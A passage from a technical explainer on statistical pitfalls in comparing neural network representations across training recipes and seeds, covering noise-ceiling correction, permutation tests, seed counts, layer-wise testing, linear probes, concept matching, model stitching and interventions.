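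The lower bound can also mislead if researchers compare it with the wrong score. An average is less noisy than one person's data, so correlations with an average are higher. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the correlation is about 0.5 between two people but about 0.71 between one person and the average of the others. In the invented example, a component-trained network would score about 0.91 against the average table of four others. Comparing that with the 0.66 between single networks would exaggerate the gap.

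*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal* also applies Spearman's correction. One vision model's table of distances correlated 0.390 with the participants' average brain table, which had a reliability of 0.732, so the corrected value is $0.390/\sqrt{0.732}=0.456$. The correction uses only the brain table's reliability because the model's table contains no measurement noise. This is appropriate for a claim about one trained network, but a claim about its training recipe would also have to account for variation between seeds.

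### When the corrected score misleads

The correction treats everything that changes with the seed as noise, which can include a component. In the earlier example, only the component-trained networks represented roundness, each in its own form. They had a CKA of 0.80 with each other and 0.89 with label-only networks. Two label-only networks would have a CKA of 1, so the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.80\times1}=0.89$ and the corrected similarity is 1.00, even though the label-only networks don't represent roundness.

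General picture features, such as edges and lighting, can also raise the corrected score. In the earlier example with ten shared directions for these features, the corrected similarity is 0.91, higher than the 0.85 above, even though the label-only network has neither component.

An average similarity can also be far from every individual network's score. Suppose half of the label-only networks match the reference perfectly and score 1 against it, while the other half have all learned the same unrelated shortcut and score 0. If component-trained networks don't vary at all, the average similarity is 0.50 both across recipes and among the label-only networks, and the corrected similarity is 0.71.

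Seeds don't have to add unrelated directions, either. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes a four-neuron code with a free angle, two versions of which can have a CKA of only 0.82. If all label-only networks learned one version and all component-trained networks learned the other, the correction would leave the 0.82 unchanged and make it look as if the networks represent different things.

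Spearman's formula also assumes that the noise in the two measurements is independent. Label-only and component-trained networks that share starting weights may violate that assumption. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In a simulation, a correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15.

Lastly, the corrected score can rise because the same-recipe similarities fall. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, saw a related effect in recordings of people imagining movements. They trained networks with a penalty meant to make the representations of different people more alike. As they increased the penalty, agreement between people fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the noise ceiling fell further, so the gap between the two shrank by 0.057 and gave a false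 impression of progress. They point out that dividing by the ceiling can mislead in the same way. A corrected similarity should therefore always appear next to the three scores used to calculate it.

### A difference instead of a ratio

A simpler statistic is the mean same-recipe similarity minus the cross-recipe similarity. Writing $s_X$ for the latter,

$$D=\frac{s_L+s_C}{2}-s_X.$$

In the example, $D = 0.78-0.66=0.12$. Calculating $D$ involves no division, so it stays stable even when the same-recipe similarities are close to zero.

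$D$ is half the squared distance between the two recipes' average tables. It is therefore zero only if those tables have the same direction and the same length. The more a group varies, the shorter its average table, because the differences between its networks partly cancel. So if the groups differ only in spread, $D$ is still positive, with an expected value of

$$\frac{(\sqrt{s_L}-\sqrt{s_C})^2}{2}.$$

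Unequal spread accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.12 when the same-recipe similarities are 0.70 and 0.86. If they were 0.95 and 0.20, it would contribute 0.14. Using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean removes this contribution and gives $0.776-0.66=0.116$ for the first pair.

### Ten networks are not 45 data points

Five networks from each of two recipes make 45 pairs, 20 within the recipes and 25 across them. A $t$-test on the 45 scores isn't suitable because it assumes the scores are independent, and each network appears in nine of them. A single odd network can therefore shift a fifth of the scores.

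If each network raises or lowers all of its scores by its own amount, the true standard error of a same-recipe average is about $\sqrt{n-1}$ times what the usual formula gives, where $n$ is the number of networks. That is a factor of 2 for five networks and 3 for ten. Nastase and colleagues discuss the same problem with pairs of people and advise never using a one-sample $t$-test on pairwise scores. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, which compares groups of sighted and blind people, used permutation tests for this reason.

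A permutation test works on whole networks:

1. Calculate $D$ for the real groups.
2. Pool the networks and divide them into two groups of the original sizes in every possible way.
3. Recalculate $D$ each time, reusing the CKA scores already computed.
4. The $p$-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, for which $D$ is at least as large as the real value.

Shuffling the individual scores instead would ignore the links between pairs and, as Nastase and colleagues note, produce too many false positives. This test also differs from the permutation null over inputs, which is used to test whether two networks have anything in common. Here the null hypothesis is that the label-only and component-trained networks come from the same distribution, so a low $p$-value could reflect a difference in spread.

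To get a confidence interval, researchers can resample whole networks with replacement within each recipe and recalculate the scores. A resample often contains the same network twice, and Nastase and colleagues recommend dropping pairs that compare a subject with itself. With five networks, about a fifth of the same-recipe pairs compare a network with itself. Keeping them would raise the label-only average from 0.70 to about 0.76 and leave the cross-recipe score unchanged, so part of the gap would be spurious. With so few networks, the intervals also tend to be too narrow.

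### The minimum number of seeds

With $n$ networks per recipe, there are $\binom{2n}{n}$ ways to divide them. Swapping the names of the groups doesn't change $D$, so at least two divisions always give the real value. The smallest possible $p$-value is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

If each label-only network shares its seed with one component-trained network, the test can only swap group labels within these pairs, so with $n$ pairs the smallest possible $p$-value is $2/2^n$.

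| Networks per recipe | Smallest $p$, separate seeds | Smallest $p$, shared seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

With three networks per recipe, the number Park trained for each combination of tasks, no difference, however large, can reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Four per recipe can reach it only if the real division gives the largest $D$ of all 35 distinct divisions. With five, the real division's $D$ has to be among the six largest of 126, which leaves some room for an unusual run. The groups can differ in size, so if one recipe takes a lot of compute to train, three networks of that kind and six of the other can reach a p-value of 0.012.

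A precise estimate takes more networks than these minimums. If each same-recipe average in the example could be off by ±0.05, the corrected similarity could be from 0.80 to 0.91. Notaro and colleagues attributed 57–69% of the variance in their similarity measures to the seed, and with no penalty their noise ceiling ranged from 0.252 to 0.456 across just three seeds. Five networks per recipe is a sensible minimum, and eight to ten would be better if the same-recipe scores vary a lot.

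### New seeds and new pictures

Training more seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test pictures. Two recipes could differ reliably on one test set of 1,000 pictures but not on the next 1,000. To separate the uncertainty due to seeds from the uncertainty due to pictures, researchers can resample the networks with the pictures fixed, then resample the pictures with the networks fixed.

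Leutenegger trained small image classifiers with four learning rules, including backpropagation, the standard method. He compared these and an untrained network, with five seeds of each, with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 pictures. For the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region involved in recognising objects, the standard deviation of each kind of network's scores across seeds was at most 0.002. All five backpropagation networks scored higher than all five untrained ones, so a permutation test over networks would give $p=0.008$ for the difference in their average scores, the lowest value possible with five seeds.

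But when Leutenegger resampled the pictures, the 95% interval for the untrained score minus the backpropagation score ran from −0.014 to 0.004. The two kinds of network seem to differ on these 720 pictures, but we can't tell whether they would differ on others. Picture sampling may matter less when researchers compare two networks, because activations don't have the measurement noise of brain scans.

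Leutenegger used the same resampled pictures for every network, so his intervals account for pictures that raise or lower both scores together. He also dropped the pairs that matched a picture with itself. For debiased CKA, it's simpler to split the pictures into separate sets and repeat the calculation on each.

Neither kind of resampling covers choices in the analysis. Leutenegger's headline result was that untrained networks scored 0.031 higher than backpropagation networks at V1, an early visual region, with an interval well above zero. He has since added a note that the result isn't robust. In the set of networks he re-tested, standardising each unit's activations changed the difference from +0.030 to −0.011. The follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026), tried 36 combinations of normalisation and distance measure and found that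 the sign of the difference depended on the combination.

### Testing every layer

The corrected similarity and $D$ need to be calculated separately for each layer, because same-recipe similarities change with depth. An average over all layers could hide a gap that appears only near the output. Xie and colleagues published same-recipe and cross-recipe averages for four layers, which are the scores needed for the correction.

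Testing many layers makes false positives more likely. With 18 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 60%. The chance is lower for real layers, because neighbouring layers give similar results. The simplest fix is to divide the threshold by 18, but that would require a $p$-value below 0.003, which is impossible with five networks per recipe.

Nastase and colleagues describe a better method for brain scans, where researchers test thousands of locations at once. When the method is used on layers, each permutation regroups the networks in the same way at every layer, and only the largest $D$ across the layers is recorded. A layer is significant if its real $D$ exceeds 95% of these maximums. This accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, and with five networks per recipe the p-value can still be as low as 0.008. If $D$ varies much more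 at some layers than at others, it first needs to be divided by its standard deviation over the permutations. Otherwise, the layers where it varies most will determine the threshold for all of them.

A full report would give the three average similarities at each layer, the corrected similarity, and $D$ with its $p$-value. It would also plot the individual scores, state the number of networks and pictures, and give separate intervals for each. Li and Ni recommend deciding before the analysis what to average over and what to report separately. For this comparison, that means averaging over seeds and reporting each layer separately.

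## Can the components be tested for without comparing whole representations?

A layer that holds both components perfectly can get a lower similarity score than a layer that has lost part of them. The next table compares idealised layers with the reference from the running example, which holds only $a$ and $b$. The last column gives the accuracy of the best linear probe for redness, where chance is 50%.

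| What the layer holds | Linear CKA with the reference | Probe accuracy for redness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ and $b$, plus 50 free directions of half the variance | 0.37 | 100% |
| $a$ and $b$, with $b$ stretched tenfold | 0.71 | 100% |
| one unit for each of the four combinations | 0.82 | 100% |
| OR and AND (network A, which computes XOR) | 0.63 | 75% |
| the AND label only | 0.47 | 75% |
| the XOR label only | 0.00 | 50% |

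CKA ranks the first layer below network A because it counts the 50 free directions, which are unrelated to colour or roundness. In Park's city networks, a real case, the coordinates were easy to read but CKA was as low as about 0.5. Narrower tests leave out most of what a layer contains and check for the components, or for whatever the later layers need.

### A probe for each component

The simplest test is to freeze a network, record one layer's activations, and fit a logistic regression, called a probe, that predicts $a$ from them. Researchers then score the probe on new pictures and repeat the procedure for $b$, for each layer and for every seed in both groups. The pictures must be new because a linear probe on a layer of 512 units can perfectly fit about half of all possible yes-or-no labellings of 1,026 pictures, including meaningless ones.

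The component-trained networks show how well a probe can do when training has required the component, and untrained networks show how well it can do with the architecture alone. For an easy component, the architecture can be enough. Hermann and Lampinen, for example, decoded colour perfectly from an untrained network.

The label can also inflate the probe's accuracy. In the table, a probe on a layer that holds only the AND label can tell whether a shape is red 75% of the time, because every shape with label 1 is red and two thirds of the others aren't. If the probe is instead run only on pictures with label 0, and its accuracy is averaged over red and non-red shapes, such a layer scores 50%.

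Control labels guard against a different mistake, which is assuming that a component has its own direction because a probe can read it. Sevetlidis notes that what a probe shows depends on its capacity and on the controls used with it. Suppose there are ten components, including redness, and a coin flip assigns a yes or no to each of their 1,024 combinations. A linear probe could almost never read these random labels from ten component directions. If it reads them from a real layer as easily as it reads redness, the layer separates whole combinations, and the result for redness is no evidence that redness has its own direction.

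Probe accuracy seems fairly stable across seeds. Ding and colleagues probed all 12 layers of ten BERT models and found that accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed. They also compared each layer's CKA distance from the most accurate layer with the gap in probe accuracy between the two. The rank correlation was 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks, but only 0.51 and 0.37 on two image tasks with five ResNets. So at least for the image networks, probes detect differences that CKA doesn't.

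Probing also simplifies the statistics. Each network gets its own score, so five networks per recipe give ten scores, without the overlapping pairs that complicate CKA. The permutation test over whole networks still applies, with the difference in mean accuracy replacing $D$.

A linear probe can miss a component in an early layer even if later layers extract it with nonlinear steps. It also can't distinguish two groups of networks that both score 99%.

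### Matching concepts across networks

Probes need a list of components. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a test that finds its own. For a given class, they cut each image into 16 patches, run the patches through a network and collect the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per patch. They then approximate it as

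$$A\approx UW,$$

where the ten rows of $W$ are patterns of activation, called concepts, and $U$ records how strongly each patch shows each concept. The entries of $U$ can't be negative. To see whether a second network has the same concepts, they fit a sparse linear model that predicts each column of $U$ from the second network's activations. The score for a concept is the correlation between predicted and actual values on new images.

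They tested this on a concept they had planted. One network was trained on bird photographs in which a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. In the other network's training pictures, the square appeared on half of all birds, so it did not help identify the species. The first network developed a concept for the square, and the second network's activations predicted that concept with a correlation of about 0. Two other concepts for the eider, its black and white plumage and the water behind it, still matched closely between the networks.

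To measure how much the seed alone changes a network, Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned networks on bird species after they had been pretrained with DINO or MAE, two methods that learn from images without labels. The average similarity in the last layer was about 0.89 between two DINO networks fine-tuned with different seeds, and about 0.80 between a DINO and an MAE network for both seeds.

A gap of 0.09 is suggestive, but the two DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights. Networks trained from scratch would probably agree less, which would shrink the gap. Two MAE networks were also not compared with each other, so part of the gap could come from greater variation among MAE networks.

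In a second experiment, small networks trained from scratch with two different seeds had very similar concepts. Leaving 169 classes of waterbird out of the training data made only slightly more concepts dissimilar, although accuracy fell from 34% to 25%. Adding photographs of cars made a much larger difference, and pretraining on ImageNet made the largest.

The main weakness is the step that extracts the concepts. It may combine ears and snouts into one concept for one network but separate them into two for another. Predicting each of the first network's concepts from all of the second network's activations, instead of pairing concepts one to one, reduces this problem. The number of concepts also matters, because extracting 20 instead of 10 produced disproportionately many dissimilar ones. Because the factorisation is fitted to reproduce the activations as closely as possible, it can miss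 a component with little variance, as CKA does.

A researcher who already has component labels can use them in place of $U$, which turns the method back into a probe. Concept matching is more useful for finding things the labels don't cover, such as a shortcut that only the label-only networks use.

### Stitching two networks together

The stitching test in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* keeps both networks frozen and trains only the joining layer $s$. If $B_{\le\ell}$ is the lower part of one network and $A_{>\ell}$ the upper part of the other, the stitching penalty is

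$$\min_s\ \mathrm{error}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathrm{error}(A).$$

The joining layer has to be simple, usually linear, or it could learn the task by itself. In the paper's check for this, stitching in the lower part of an untrained network gave a high penalty, especially at later layers.

Networks trained from different seeds differ little when tested by joining them. Two networks with different starting weights could be joined at any layer with at most 3 percentage points of extra error, but their CKA varied widely and could be as low as 0.

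One experiment in the paper comes close to comparing a label-only network with a component-trained one. It joined the lower layers of a network trained only to tell objects from animals to the upper layers of a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 categories. The coarse label follows from the category, much as AND follows from its components. The ten-category network performed about as well with the first half of the coarse network's layers as with its own, but worse with the later layers. So a network may compute more than its label requires and lose the extra information near the output.

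### What a successful stitch can hide

Later work found that stitching succeeds too easily. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every block of each of 16 small ResNets to every block of the others. Accuracy was high whenever the lower part was cut at the same relative depth as the upper part or later, even if the two layers were far apart. Either the joining layer only has to pass on the class, or it produces unnatural activations that happen to lead to the right answer. Their attempt to tell these explanations apart was inconclusive.

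Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran the layer-matching test on ten ResNet-18 networks with different seeds. Ordinary stitching identified the corresponding layer 35% of the time, compared with 96% for linear CKA. Even within a single network, it scored a layer as most similar to itself only 64% of the time. They argue that the joining layer creates activations unlike any the upper network normally receives. When they instead fitted the joining layer to reproduce the upper network's usual activations and compared layers by the remaining mismatch, they identified the right layer 92.5% of the time. But this version penalises every mismatch, including in directions the later layers don't use, so it shares some of the problems of whole-layer scores.

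Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image networks. Clusters are enough for stitching to succeed if the joining layer can map each one to a place that the upper network assigns to the right class.

Stitching could mislead us if we score only the label. In the running example, suppose we stitch a layer that holds only the AND label into a component-trained network. The joining layer can turn label 1 into the activations for a red, round shape and label 0 into those for a shape that is neither. The stitched network then gets every label right, even though the added layer doesn't hold the components. Its redness output is right only 75% of the time, because it is wrong about every shape that is red but not round. Researchers should therefore train and score the stitch on the component outputs. The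 stitch then works like a probe with already trained nonlinear layers on top, which may suit early layers better than a linear probe.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) present a more demanding version in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They adjust random noise until the lower network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. They then fit the joining layer on these synthetic images, using the upper network's own responses to them as targets, and test it on real images. If the lower network relies on a single coloured pixel, its synthetic images may contain little else, so the upper network responds to them quite differently than it does to the originals.

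Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four lower networks into the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, another seed, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images where one pixel's colour revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, all four scored as highly similar in the deep layers. With the synthetic images, similarity fell more sharply for each successive network, and for the pixel network it soon reached chance. They acknowledge that there is no true similarity value to check these scores against. Their method also lowers the score for another seed, so it needs a seed baseline as much as CKA does.

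### Holding a component and using it

The main objection to these tests is that a network may encode a component without using it. The extreme case is Sevetlidis's added redness unit, which a probe can read but the rest of the network does not use.

Researchers can test for a component by changing it inside the network and checking whether the label changes too. After fitting a probe for redness, they can shift a picture's activations along the probe's direction until the probe's answer reverses, then run the remaining layers. Lampinen and colleagues did this with their hard feature. A shift of equal length in a random direction is a useful control.

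It isn't enough to see that the label changes. Suppose a layer holds only the AND label. The best probe for redness then relies on the label, so a shift along its direction moves the label too:

| Shape | Change | Label if the network applies AND to the components | Label if the layer holds only the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red and round | remove redness | 1 becomes 0 | 1 becomes 0 |
| round only | add redness | 0 becomes 1 | 0 becomes 1 |
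| red only | remove redness | stays 0 | stays 0 |
| neither | add redness | stays 0 | 0 becomes 1 |

The results differ only for shapes that are neither red nor round, so researchers should report each of the four combinations separately. They should also check that the shift doesn't change the roundness probe's output, because a direction that carries both components would confound the test.

In a related test, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's strengths in $U$ with values predicted from a second network, then rebuilt the activations and ran the final layer. Worse predictions changed the output more when the concept mattered to the network's decisions, but the output hardly changed for unimportant concepts, even when the prediction was poor. So two networks can differ in a concept without the difference affecting what they do.

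Interventions can give both false positives and false negatives. A large shift may produce activations that no real picture would, an objection also made to stitching. And if the layer also encodes redness elsewhere, changing one copy may not change the label. A label that follows the rule for all four combinations is good evidence that the network uses the component, but an unchanged label is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

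### Do these tests vary less between seeds?

Probes can probably test for the components without comparing whole representations. In Sevetlidis's bird classifiers, a probe's accuracy barely changed from seed to seed, while the layer's effective rank varied widely. Stitching penalties also vary little between seeds. But a small spread is only useful if the test still responds to real differences, and ordinary stitching gives good results even for networks that have little in common. A fairer standard is the gap between the two training recipes divided by the spread across seeds, which also makes it possible to compare tests that use different units.

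None of these studies provides that ratio for label-only and component-trained networks. The probing results come from language models and from classifiers trained on labels, and the concept-matching baseline comes from only a few pairs of networks. Interventions have the least evidence. Kondapaneni and colleagues' replacement results compare models that differ in architecture, size or pretraining, so they don't show how often two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds would both contain a component that only one of them uses.
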